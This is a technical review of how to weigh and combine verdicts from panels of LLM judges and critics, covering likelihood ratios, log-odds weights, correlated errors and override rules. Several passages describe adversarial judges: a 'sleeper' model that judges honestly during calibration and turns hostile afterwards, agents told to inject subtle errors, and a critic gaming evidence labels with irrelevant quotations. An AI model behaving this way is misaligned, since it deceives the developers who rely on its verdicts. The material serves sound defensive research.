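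On JudgeBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, the seven judges on a panel were mostly either all right or all wrong by the second round. Debate can therefore raise average accuracy and still remove the disagreement that a developer could have used to spot the panel's errors. The method stops debate early once the number of correct judges settles down, which lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point. But counting correct judges requires an answer key, so a developer would need labelled examples to choose the stopping point.

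### Recording verdicts before and after discussion

Saving every judge's verdict before the judges read one another's keeps a record of the panel's original disagreement. The developer can then compare the vote before discussion with the vote after it and see which objections disappeared. The first verdicts are also the closest thing the panel has to independent votes.

The system should also log every later change of verdict, with the old and new verdicts, the reason and the evidence that prompted it. In the kidney example, an entry might record that the critic moved from 1 to 4 because "the other judges found the answer acceptable". That reason contains no information about the dose, so the objection should stay open until someone cites evidence against it. In code review, such a log would have shown that Qiu and Gill's critic withdrew its report of a real bug after a reply that cited no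 code.

The reason a model gives for changing its verdict may not be the real one, but two further checks can help. Asking the critic for a private verdict in a separate call, as Mansuri and colleagues did, can reveal dissent it no longer states. Asking some judges to reconsider without showing them the other verdicts, as Hao and colleagues did, shows how many changes would have happened anyway.

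None of these experiments tested whether such a log improves a panel's decisions. The log is more certain to help a developer tell a withdrawn objection from a refuted one, and use that distinction to decide whether a minority verdict should override the majority.

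## How much weight should a critic's objection carry?

A critic's objection is evidence that an output is wrong, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the critic judges other outputs. An objection should count for a lot if the critic rarely objects to sound work, but for very little if it objects to almost everything.

### The likelihood ratio

The usual measure of how strongly evidence favours one possibility over another is the *likelihood ratio*. For an objection, it is

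*share of wrong outputs the critic objects to / share of right outputs it objects to*

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of error before the objection by this ratio gives the odds after it. (Odds are the chance that the output is wrong divided by the chance that it is right, so a 20% chance of error means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.)

Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong outputs and 30% of right ones, and one output in five is wrong. Of 1,000 outputs, it objects to 160 of the 200 wrong ones and 240 of the 800 right ones, so 40% of its 400 objections fall on wrong outputs. In terms of odds, an objection multiplies the odds of error by the critic's likelihood ratio, 0.8/0.3 = 2.67, which raises them from 0.25 to 0.67. An output this critic objects to is therefore still more likely to be right than wrong, even though the critic catches most errors.

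A critic that always objects has a ratio of 100%/100% = 1, so its objection does not change the odds. The same is true of a critic that objects to half of all outputs at random.

The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If only one output in fifty is wrong, an objection from the invented critic raises the chance of error from 2% to about 5%.

Real critics can do much better than this one. The table below compares five critics, using the error rates that Elasky and colleagues reported and an assumed rate of one wrong output in five.

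| Critic | Task | Likelihood ratio of an objection | Chance of error after an objection | Chance of error after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logic | 78 | 95% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Logic | 16 | 80% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 15 | 78% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 12 | 75% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 4 | 50% | 10% |

The figure of 78 is very uncertain because it depends on a false objection rate that was rounded to 1% and could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. The last two columns also show that a critic's objection can be much stronger evidence than its approval. An objection from Claude Opus 4.6 is good evidence of a fault, but its approval is weak evidence that there is none, because it missed about half of the wrong solutions.

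### What merging two kinds of objection throws away

Now suppose the invented critic has to label each objection as either backed by cited evidence or a bare concern, much as Qiu and Gill's critic does. It raises objections with evidence against 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, and bare concerns against 20% of wrong outputs and 25% of right ones. In total, it still objects to 80% of wrong outputs and 30% of right ones.

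| Critic's report | Wrong outputs (of 200) | Right outputs (of 800) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection with evidence | 120 | 40 | 12 | 75% |
| Bare concern | 40 | 200 | 0.8 | 16.7% |
| No objection | 40 | 560 | 0.29 | 6.7% |
| *Any objection, types merged* | 160 | 240 | 2.67 | 40% |

The 40% figure is an average over 160 objections that are usually right and 240 that are usually wrong, so it describes neither kind.

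Merging the types of objection leads to more mistakes in practice. Suppose that accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one do equal harm. If the developer can see only whether the critic objected, rejecting every output with an objection makes 280 mistakes (240 right outputs rejected and 40 wrong ones accepted). Accepting everything makes 200, so the critic appears useless. If the developer can also see the type of each of those same objections, rejecting only the outputs with cited evidence against them makes 120 mistakes (40 right outputs rejected and 80 wrong ones accepted).

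A bare concern slightly lowers the chance of error, from 20% to 16.7%, even though the critic objected. The critic usually finds evidence when there is a real fault, so a concern without evidence is partly a sign that it looked and found nothing. The output is still more likely to be wrong than one the critic approved.

These rates are invented, and typed objections help only if the label reliably separates stronger objections from weaker ones. If the critic learns to attach an irrelevant quotation to every concern because evidence increases an objection's weight, the 5% in the first row rises towards 30% and the distinction disappears. A developer can guard against the crudest version of this by counting evidence only if another program or judge confirms that the citation exists and is relevant to the claim.

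### Adding up several judges: log-odds weights

The same reasoning extends to a whole panel. Suppose that, once we fix whether the output is right or wrong, no judge's report depends on any other's. The probability of a particular set of reports on a wrong output is then the product of the judges' individual probabilities, and likewise for a right output. Dividing one product by the other gives

*odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ... × ratioₙ*

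and taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

*log odds after = log odds before + log ratio₁ + ... + log ratioₙ*

Each judge's weight is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. If a judge is correct with probability *p* on both right and wrong outputs, the ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*) for a vote to reject and the inverse for a vote to accept. The judge's weight is then log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which the system adds for a rejection and subtracts for an acceptance. The weight is 0 for a judge that is correct half the time, 1.10 at 75% and 2.20 at 90%, so one 90% judge balances exactly two 75% judges. An ordinary majority vote is the special case in which every judge has the same weight.

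A critic usually needs a separate weight for each report it can make, because it rarely raises false objections and misses real faults at the same rate. The invented critic's weights are +2.48 for an objection with evidence, −0.22 for a bare concern and −1.25 for no objection.

Suppose this critic cites evidence against an answer and three other judges accept it, as in the kidney example. Let each of those judges reject 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. An acceptance then has the ratio 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 and a weight of −0.81. Starting from a 20% chance of error, the log odds are

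*−1.39 + 2.48 − (3 × 0.81) = −1.34*

which is a 21% chance. The three acceptances have almost exactly cancelled the objection.

A judge that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its vote counts towards the opposite verdict. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) uses this as a defence against models that persistently argue for wrong answers. Three fairly small models discuss a question through typed moves, which propose an answer, challenge another model's proposal or concede to it. The aggregation rule counts which answer each move supports or opposes, ignoring the wording of the arguments, and weights the count by each model's reliability on labelled cases. Under attack, the corrupted model's estimated reliability was between 0.18 and 0.24, compared with 0.55 to 0.66 for the genuine models. A model with a reliability of 0.2 gets a weight of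 −1.39, equal and opposite to the weight of a model with a reliability of 0.8, so its votes become useful once the system has identified it.

Without an attack, the method was 1.7 points more accurate than choosing the most common answer, but less accurate than a recalibrated baseline in the same study. The method also treats all challenges from a given model alike. This protects it from persuasive nonsense, but loses the distinction, described above, between challenges that cite evidence and those that don't.

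### When judges are not independent

The 21% figure assumes that the three accepting judges overlook faults independently. If they always give the same verdict, their three acceptances count as one, and the log odds become −1.39 + 2.48 − 0.81 = 0.28, a 57% chance of error. So the same four reports can mean that the answer is probably fine or probably wrong, depending on how much the judges' errors overlap.

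Real judges fall between these extremes, and stronger judges aren't necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three judges provided only about 1.4 effective votes. The correlation was only 0.07 when a frontier judge was paired with a smaller open-weight judge.

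Ignoring this overlap can make a panel far too confident. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) combined 38 judges' verdicts on the 350 answer pairs in JudgeBench. Log-odds weights raised accuracy from 70.4% for a majority vote to 73.9%. But log loss, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.568 to 1.231. The likely reason is that the rule counts every overlapping vote as fresh evidence. (On Kohli's correlated panel, weighting by accuracy barely helped at all.)

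If a judge rejects an answer because it read the critic's objection during discussion, adding the critic's and the judge's weights also counts the same evidence twice. The calculation should therefore use the verdicts saved before discussion.

Balasubramanian and colleagues represent the overlap with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. Let *xⱼ* be 1 if judge *j* rejects the output and 0 if it accepts. For wrong outputs, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

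*exp(Σ hⱼxⱼ + Σ wⱼₖxⱼxₖ)*

Here *hⱼ* is judge *j*'s own tendency to reject, and *wⱼₖ*, with one term for each pair, is the tendency of judges *j* and *k* to reject together. Right outputs have their own set of *h* and *w* values. Dividing the two probabilities and taking logarithms gives

*log odds of error = b + Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ bⱼₖxⱼxₖ*

where *aⱼ* and *bⱼₖ* are the differences between the values for wrong and right outputs, and *b* is a constant that includes the starting odds.

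If two judges' tendency to reject together is equally strong on right and wrong outputs, their pair term is zero. When this holds for every pair, the result is again a weighted vote, with weights that already account for the overlap. If the tendency is stronger on wrong outputs, the pair term is positive, and no set of individual weights can reproduce it.

Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed a case with three judges in which assuming independence leads to the wrong label. Two of the judges behave very similarly, and the third usually differs from them. For one set of votes, the calculation that assumes independence gives one label a probability of 96.8%, when the correct probability is 3.8%. The calculation uses the right error rate for every judge, so the mistake comes entirely from multiplying the rates as if the judges were independent. However, the case is rather contrived, because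 the two similar judges usually vote for the wrong label and this set of votes occurs only about once in 400 items.

Their first theorem shows that a rule that assumes independence can lose all the information in the votes. Suppose each judge votes yes half the time on both kinds of item. On one kind, the judges mostly agree with each other (sometimes all yes, sometimes all no), while on the other their votes split evenly. No judge's vote is informative alone, so a rule that assumes independence can only guess the more common kind. A rule that measures how lopsided the vote is has an error rate that approaches zero as the panel grows. The second theorem, for judges that are individually better than chance, is the limit to Condorcet's result described earlier. If half of all items are of the first kind and the judges jointly settle on the wrong answer in 20% of those, the independence rule's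 error rate approaches 10% as the panel grows.

In the experiments, most of the practical benefit on two of the three tasks came from the simpler version, in which the judges' tendency to vote together doesn't depend on the true label.

| Task | Weights assuming independence | Ising, same pair tendencies | Ising, pair tendencies vary with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
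| Is the comment toxic? | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Is the summary accurate? | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The six judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, and none was a critic. The amount of data the method needs grows quickly with the size of the panel, because six judges form 15 pairs and 20 would form 190.

A developer with a small panel may not need anything more complex than a plain majority. Hossain and colleagues built a selector that uses 100 labelled examples to choose among four ways of deciding which majority verdicts to trust. One of the four discounts agreement between judges with correlated errors. The selector chose the plain majority on all eight sets of factual questions.

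### Weights learned from past performance

The methods so far estimate weights once and then fix them. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, update them after every question. Each agent starts with a credibility score, for example 0.5. When the team has answered, an outside judge rewards the answer with a value between −1 and 1, and each agent receives a contribution score for its share in producing that answer. The update is

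*new credibility = old credibility × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)*

With a learning rate of 0.1, if an agent's contribution to a completely wrong answer is 0.4, its score falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.48. A coordinator model then receives the scores when it combines the agents' next answers.

If the agents answer separately, the system can calculate each agent's contribution as its Shapley value, which is the average change in reward when its answer is added to each possible subset of the others' answers. If the agents talk to each other, this calculation would require rerunning the discussion for every subset, so the judge model instead reads the conversation and assigns the contributions.

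The paper's two worked examples don't follow its published formula. In a team of five, the average contribution is 0.2. After a wrong answer, agents with a contribution of exactly 0.2 kept their credibility scores, while those above it lost credibility and those below it gained. The numbers fit if the system first subtracts 0.2 from each contribution and uses a learning rate of about 0.1.

Under either version of the formula, the method suits answerers better than critics, because it rewards influence on the team's answer. A critic that correctly raises no objection contributes little to a good answer, so the published formula barely raises its score, and the version in the examples lowers it. To learn how much to trust a critic's objections, a system would have to score each one as right or wrong, whether or not the team acted on it.

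Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B), with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Three of the five models had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Credibility scoring raised accuracy over the same coordinator without the scores in nearly every combination of model, task and team layout, mostly by 5 to 26 percentage points, though it lowered accuracy by 7 points in one combination. It also beat majority voting on multiple-choice mathematics but lost to it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that mistakes in assigning contributions had corrupted the scores.

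One of their examples shows such a mistake. The correct answer was D, but the team answered C. One agent had answered C at every step, yet the judge rated its contribution as average, so it lost no credibility. Another agent had wavered and ended on D, but it lost credibility because the judge rated its contribution as the highest.

A weaker judge makes this much worse. When Llama 3.2 3B replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge of the Qwen team on GSM8K, accuracy fell by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two contribution scores for five agents. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, GPT-4o mini often rewarded programs that didn't work, even though it was given a reference solution and the test functions. On 50 of these tasks, a single Llama agent was right 32% of the time before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores was right 16% of the time in one layout and 12%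 in another. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge good enough to fix this might do better by answering the questions itself.

*VoirDire* (2026) estimates weights without judging any answers. It rewrites the material in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict and measures how much each judge's scores change. Judges whose scores changed more tended to agree less with the correct scores, though the strength of this relationship varied between datasets. The method generally gave these judges lower weights. A developer could test a critic similarly by rewording an answer and checking whether the critic raises the same objection. This would expose a critic that objects to style, but not one that consistently misunderstands the subject.

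### Stated confidence as a weight

A critic can also state how confident it is, and using that number as the weight requires no labelled cases. But models are often confident when they are wrong. The gpt-oss judge that approved a faulty program after a sound objection stated a confidence of 0.99. In Stan and Napoletano's data, even unanimous panels were wrong 18% of the time. Their aggregation rule ignores stated confidence, so a model can't gain influence by exaggerating it.

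Other experiments have found some value in weighting votes by stated confidence. Tillmann describes a 2024 comparison by Chen and colleagues of a plain majority vote, votes weighted by stated confidence, and votes weighted by confidence after correcting for the models' general overconfidence. The third did slightly better than the other two. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times on eight classification tasks. Weighting its answers by stated confidence beat a majority vote, and a score from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. According to the study, this suggests that higher confidence goes with better answers, but doesn't show that the numbers are accurate probabilities. All 16 answers also came from one model. On a mixed panel, a model that habitually reports 9 would outweigh a more accurate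 one that habitually reports 6.

How much confidence-weighted voting helps depends partly on how the models were trained. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares GRPO, RLCR and RLCM, which rewards a model for revealing useful signs of uncertainty at every step of its reasoning. Models trained with RLCM and GRPO were almost equally accurate on single answers, but confidence-weighted voting consistently helped more after RLCM than after GRPO or RLCR, where the gains were limited.

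Confidence can also be estimated from a model's behaviour. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) measures how widely a model's repeated answers spread over the options and gives more influence to models whose answers vary less. This beat a majority vote by 2.24 percentage points on the harder part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. A panel could similarly run a critic several times and count how often it raises the same fault, although a critic with a fixed misconception would still score highly.

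It is safest to treat a critic's stated confidence as another field to check against past cases. If only half of the objections a critic marked "90% sure" were to outputs that were actually wrong, a developer should read 90% as 50%, at least while the overall share of wrong outputs stays about the same.

### How many labelled cases a critic needs

Estimating a likelihood ratio requires outputs already labelled right or wrong. Stan and Napoletano found that about 25 labelled cases were enough for their method and for every other label-based method they tested. But their main model estimates only one reliability figure per judge. A critic with typed objections needs two rates for each type, and the important one, the share of right outputs it objects to, is often small and hard to measure.

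Suppose a developer checks 125 outputs, of which 100 are right and 25 are wrong, and the hypothetical critic cites evidence against 5 of the right ones. That is a rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. Even if the critic's 60% rate on wrong outputs were exact, the chance that an output is wrong after such an objection could be from 57% to 87%. The 60% is also uncertain because it comes from only 25 cases.

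Small samples also produce extreme weights. If a critic makes no false objections on 20 correct outputs, its estimated ratio is infinite, so a single objection would outweigh any number of judges. Li handles a similar problem by adding one to the counts of right and wrong verdicts. A judge that was right in 4 cases out of 5 then gets a weight of log(5/2) = 0.92 instead of log 4 = 1.39. For a judge that was right in 80 cases out of 100, the weight is 1.35, because the correction has less effect in larger samples.

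Li also reports that, on RewardBench, a recalibrated panel of all 104 judges needed 75 labels to reach a log loss that the five most accurate judges needed more than 300 to reach. If the figures are right, this favours keeping weak judges, but they look implausibly good. On JudgeBench, Li reports a log loss of 0.016 after recalibration, which is possible only if the panel is right on at least 97% of pairs. Before recalibration, the same weighted votes were right on 74%. Recalibration only rescales the panel's combined score, so it is hard to see how it could add that much accuracy unless the data coded the correct answer the same way on most pairs.

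Since the ratio uses separate rates for wrong and right outputs, the labelled set doesn't need to contain them in their usual proportions. A developer whose system rarely errs can add wrong outputs to measure how often the critic catches them, and use ordinary traffic to estimate the normal error rate. Planting errors takes little effort, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, which would make the critic look better than it is.

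Developers also need to measure weights again for each kind of task. Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges from different companies averaged 92% on RewardBench but only 71% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of answer pairs about safety. Five smaller open-weight judges averaged 66% and 65%. The log-odds formula therefore gives a frontier judge nearly four times the weight of a smaller judge on RewardBench, but only about one and a half times on PKU-SafeRLHF. A developer who used the RewardBench weights for safety questions would give the frontier judges far too much influence.

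Even on a single task, the estimates hold only while the critic behaves as it did on the labelled cases. Stan and Napoletano describe a "sleeper", a model that judges honestly during calibration and turns hostile afterwards. It keeps the weight it earned during calibration until someone estimates the weights again. An ordinary update to the critic's model or a change in its instructions could also make the estimates inaccurate, so either is a reason to repeat the measurement.

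## When should one objection overturn the majority?

A panel needs a rule for acting on the developer's estimate of how likely a critic's objection is to be right. If every mistake does equal harm, the panel should override the majority only when the minority is more likely to be right. The number of judges on each side matters only because it affects how likely each side is to be right.

### The override threshold

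Let *p* be the probability that the minority is right and *q* the probability that the majority is. Overriding the majority corrects a mistake with probability *p* and introduces one with probability *q*, so it improves accuracy on average when *p* is greater than *q*. If only two verdicts are possible, such as accept and reject, one side must be right, so *p* has to exceed 50%. With more possible answers, both sides can be wrong, so *p* can be below 50%. For example, a minority answer with a 30% chance of being right should replace a majority answer with a 20% chance.

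The two mistakes often do unequal harm. Let *M* be the harm from keeping the majority's verdict when the minority was right, and *W* the harm from a wrong override. Overriding now pays when

*p × M > q × W*

With two possible verdicts, *q* equals 1 − *p*, and the condition becomes

*p > W / (W + M)*

| Harm from a missed minority, compared with a wrong override | Override when the minority's chance exceeds |
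|---|---|
| One third as much | 75% |
| The same | 50% |
| Four times as much | 20% |
| Nine times as much | 10% |

In the kidney example, the chance that the answer was wrong was 21% with independent judges and 57% with judges that always agree. If accepting a dangerous answer does as much harm as rejecting a good one, the critic's objection should overturn the majority only when the judges always agree. If accepting a dangerous answer does four times as much harm, the objection should overturn the majority in both cases.

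To test an override rule, a developer has to count both of its effects. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call a corrected mistake a rescue and a newly introduced one a regression. The change in accuracy is

*(rescues − regressions) / number of cases*

A rule with 50 rescues and 48 regressions has the same effect on accuracy as one with two rescues and no regressions, but it is far worse if wrong overrides are harmful.

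### Minority Sentinel

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier to predict from the record of a debate whether the minority is right. The panel answered questions instead of grading answers, but combining its verdicts posed the same problem. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, covering science, common sense, mathematics and factual accuracy. Each model first answered alone, then twice read the others' responses and answered again.

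The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them (25.5%). The majority vote was 74.3% accurate overall, and a rule that overrode it on only those 175 questions would have added 10.0 percentage points.

He and colleagues calculate that always siding with the minority would have lost 19.2 points, but they assume that the majority was right in all 511 splits where the minority was wrong. The loss would probably have been smaller, because most of the benchmarks allow more than two answers, so both sides could be wrong. If one side had always been right, the published totals would mean that unanimous panels were right only 74% of the time, no more often than majorities in split panels. But even if every unanimous answer had been right, the majority would have been right in about 235 splits, more than the 175 in which the minority was right.

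The classifier uses 22 features of each debate:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Debate behaviour | 10 | Whether the minority kept its answer throughout; how often each side added new arguments; how many endorsements each side received |
| Voting record | 4 | How many different answers the models first gave; how many models changed their answer |
| Quality of reasoning | 8 | GPT-4o's score from 1 to 5 for each side; whether the minority found an error in the majority's logic |

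(Two of the voting features can't help on this data. After a two-to-one split, the margin is always one vote and the number of final answers is always two.)

The classifier is a LightGBM model, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It estimates the minority's chance of being right. He et al. divided the splits into five parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other four. For each benchmark, they then chose the threshold that gave the largest gain in accuracy while overturning no more than 5% of correct majorities. The thresholds ranged from 0.60 for GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, to 0.94 for WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

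These thresholds are surprisingly high. He et al. treated wrongly overriding the majority and wrongly keeping it as equally bad, and they counted one side as right in every split, so the best threshold would be 0.5 if the classifier's probabilities were accurate. When they tried a single threshold for all six benchmarks, overriding improved accuracy only at thresholds of 0.61 or higher. The classifier therefore overestimates the minority's chance of being right, and its output is more useful for ranking splits than as a probability.

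| Method | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o as arbiter | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Best single feature | 7 | 3 | +0.23 |
| Logistic regression, same features | 24 | 12 | +0.68 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

The gain of 1.71 points is probably too high, because He and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same predictions they used to measure the result. With the best single threshold, the gain was 1.08 points, or about 19 questions. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting, which is greatest on small sets such as ARC-Challenge, with only 33 splits. Reruns with 20 random seeds gave gains of 1.31 to 2.00 points, but all used the same questions.

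GPT-4o supplies the eight features about the quality of reasoning, so the method still relies partly on a language model's judgment. Without those features, the gain falls only to 1.43 points. The three features the classifier used most often all concern how many endorsements each side received during the debate.

In six of the nine wrong overrides, the mistaken minority was GPT-4o-mini, which was instructed to distrust groupthink and keep its answer unless it found a real error in its own reasoning. The classifier treats persistence as one sign of a correct minority. This is a risk in panels with an assigned critic, because a model told to be stubborn will also persist when it is wrong.

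### Why the arbiter lost accuracy

The arbiter in this experiment was GPT-4o, which read each full debate and chose an answer. It recovered 40% of the correct minority answers, compared with 22% for Minority Sentinel, but it was right in fewer than half of the cases where it overrode the majority. He et al. attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating models.

A simpler possible explanation is that Minority Sentinel learned from labelled splits and acted only above a threshold, whereas GPT-4o had no labelled examples and had to choose an answer every time. A fairer comparison would let GPT-4o override only when it was confident, with a threshold tuned on the same data. Some of GPT-4o's 94 wrong overrides may also have replaced one wrong answer with another, and if 24 of them did, its overrides had no net effect on accuracy.

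The best method can also change when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If the published counts are accurate, the arbiter breaks even when a missed minority does 1.34 times as much harm as a wrong override (94/70). Above a ratio of about 2.7, it does better than Minority Sentinel, which leaves 136 correct minorities outvoted. Above about 4, always siding with the minority beats both. A developer facing such ratios would do well to lower Minority Sentinel's thresholds before abandoning it.

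### AgentAuditor: checking where the reasoning diverges

An arbiter that reads a whole debate has to find the decisive disagreement in a long text. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built AgentAuditor to find it first. The system works in four steps:

1. It divides each agent's reasoning into short steps, such as one calculation or one factual claim.
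2. It merges steps with similar meanings, producing a tree that branches wherever the agents' reasoning diverges.
3. At each branching point, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the branch with better support.
4. It follows that branch to the next branching point, and eventually to a final answer.

In one problem, agents had to work out how many pizzas to buy for Kate's six friends, who would each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. Cheese pizzas had 12 slices and pepperoni pizzas 8. One agent added the two kinds of slices together before converting them into pizzas, and another counted Kate as a seventh eater, although the problem included amounts only for her friends. The auditor rejected both of their branches and kept the one that led to three pizzas of each kind.

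Yang and colleagues tested AgentAuditor with small Llama and Qwen models. Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge, it was on average 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote. A single judge that read the full reasoning did worse than the vote in three of the four systems, and AgentAuditor used 45% fewer tokens than that judge. With Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest model they tried on GSM8K, the gain over voting was only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

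The auditor had an advantage in these tests because Yang and colleagues had trained it on pairs of branches, one leading to the right answer and one to a wrong answer. Two further tests, on MuSiQue and TriviaQA, help separate the effect of this training from that of the tree.

| Aggregation of three agents' answers | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8% | 59.9% |
| Single judge reading everything | 30.5% | 58.5% |
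| AgentAuditor, untrained | 32.3% | 60.9% |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 34.2% | 63.4% |

The untrained auditor beat both the vote and the single judge, so narrowing the comparison seems to help even without training. Training added about two more points.

On MuSiQue, only 25.8% of the trained auditor's overrides produced a right answer, yet they raised accuracy. Per 100 questions on which the agents disagreed, the published rates imply about 50 overrides. Roughly 13 corrected a mistake, 6 introduced one and 32 replaced one wrong answer with another. Requiring a 50% chance of being right would have been a mistake here, because the majority's answers were even less likely to be right than the replacements. (Some of these questions may have had three different answers and no real majority, so part of the gain could come from better tie-breaking.)

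On GSM8K, the auditor kept the majority's answer 97.3% of the time when the majority was right, and recovered the right answer 65.4% of the time when only a minority had it. At those rates, using the auditor raises accuracy unless correct majorities are more than 24 times as common as correct minorities. The single judge kept 89.6% of correct majorities and recovered only 6.7% of correct minorities, so it would lower accuracy whenever correct majorities are more common than correct minorities.

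### RTLC: a critic that beat the vote

*RTLC* reports the opposite of what He and colleagues found with an arbiter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave ten separate verdicts on each of 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. The same model then acted as a critic, reading all ten verdicts and writing the final one.

| | GPT-4o arbiter | RTLC critic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer questions from six benchmarks | Choose the better of two answers |
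| Material read | A debate among three different models | Ten separate verdicts from its own model |
| Number of items | 1,754 | 350 |
| Overrides | 164 | 24 |
| Right overrides | 70 (43%) | 18 (75%) |

The contrast shows that a language model reading the arguments doesn't always do worse than a vote. It also weakens He and colleagues' explanation, since the critic in RTLC presumably shared every blind spot of the model it reviewed. But the two experiments differ in task, models and material, so they can't show which difference mattered. The critic may have had an easier job because the ten verdicts it reviewed came from separate attempts, while the arbiter read arguments that the debaters had already adapted to one another.

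The figure of 18 out of 24 is also uncertain, because with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 88%. Some of the 24 may have been five-to-five ties, which the voting rule settled in favour of the first verdict, so the critic may not have overturned a majority each time.

The paper's accuracy figures don't match the count either. If the critic was right on 18 disagreements and wrong on 6, it should have 12 more correct verdicts than the vote, a gain of 3.4 points. The reported accuracy rises only from 77.7% for the vote to 78.6% for the critic, which is three verdicts. Critic outputs that the system couldn't read, which count as wrong, could explain at most five of the nine missing verdicts. If the accuracy figures are correct, the critic was right on between 13 and 16 of the 24 disagreements. That would still be better than the vote, but by much less.

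### When no judge has the right answer

An override can succeed only if at least one panel member has the right answer. On MuSiQue, when the majority vote was wrong, none of Yang and colleagues' three agents had the right answer in 83% of cases. Ma and Zhang collected 16 responses per question from three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses only 43% of the time.

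In such cases, the panel needs a new answer or a new kind of check. Ma and Zhang tried getting new answers from more reasoning by the same model, from programs that the model wrote and a computer ran, and from reasoning by a second model. For each source, they generated eight more responses and replaced the majority's answer if enough of the new responses agreed on a different one.

More reasoning from the same model rarely changed anything. Programs worked best, with 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases when at least five of the eight had to agree, and 2.59 rescues and no regressions when six had to agree. Requiring all eight to agree left overrides on only eight different questions, too few to show whether unanimity makes an override more reliable.

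A stronger second model often corrected a weaker one, but the combination never clearly beat the stronger model alone. When the weakest model supplied the original vote, a vote over the stronger model's eight responses was more accurate than the combination. A developer considering a strong arbiter for a weaker panel should therefore first test the arbiter alone. He et al. don't report how accurate GPT-4o was when it answered the questions itself.

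### Selecting one answer or synthesizing several

A system can ask a model to write a new answer that combines the majority and minority views, instead of choosing between them. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared this with choosing one existing answer, using the same team of models. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 42 open-ended tasks, including coding, ethics, science and creative writing. The system then used one of three methods to produce a final answer, and model judges compared it with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means the two were equally good.

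| Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of judges selects one answer | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| The three models vote on the best answer | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Claude Sonnet synthesizes one answer from all three | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The original judges had also selected the winning answers in the first row, so they were partly grading their own choices. The independent judges, which had not selected those answers, gave the same ranking with smaller differences. Those figures come from only two judges, because Maryanskyy and colleagues excluded a third that rated 99.6% of its comparisons as ties. No humans graded the answers.

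Maryanskyy and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. Let *B* be the average quality of the best single model's answers, *T* the average quality of the team's answers, and *O* the average quality of the best answer in each set. A selector that captures a share *s* of the gap between *T* and *O* produces answers of average quality *T + s(O − T)*. Using the team therefore beats using the best model alone when

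*s > (B − T) / (O − T)*

Whether mixing models helps or hurts depends on how good the selector is. If *B* is 7, *T* is 6 and *O* is 9, the selector must capture at least a third of the gap. The formula doesn't explain why synthesis failed, because it assumes that synthesis captures none of the gap.

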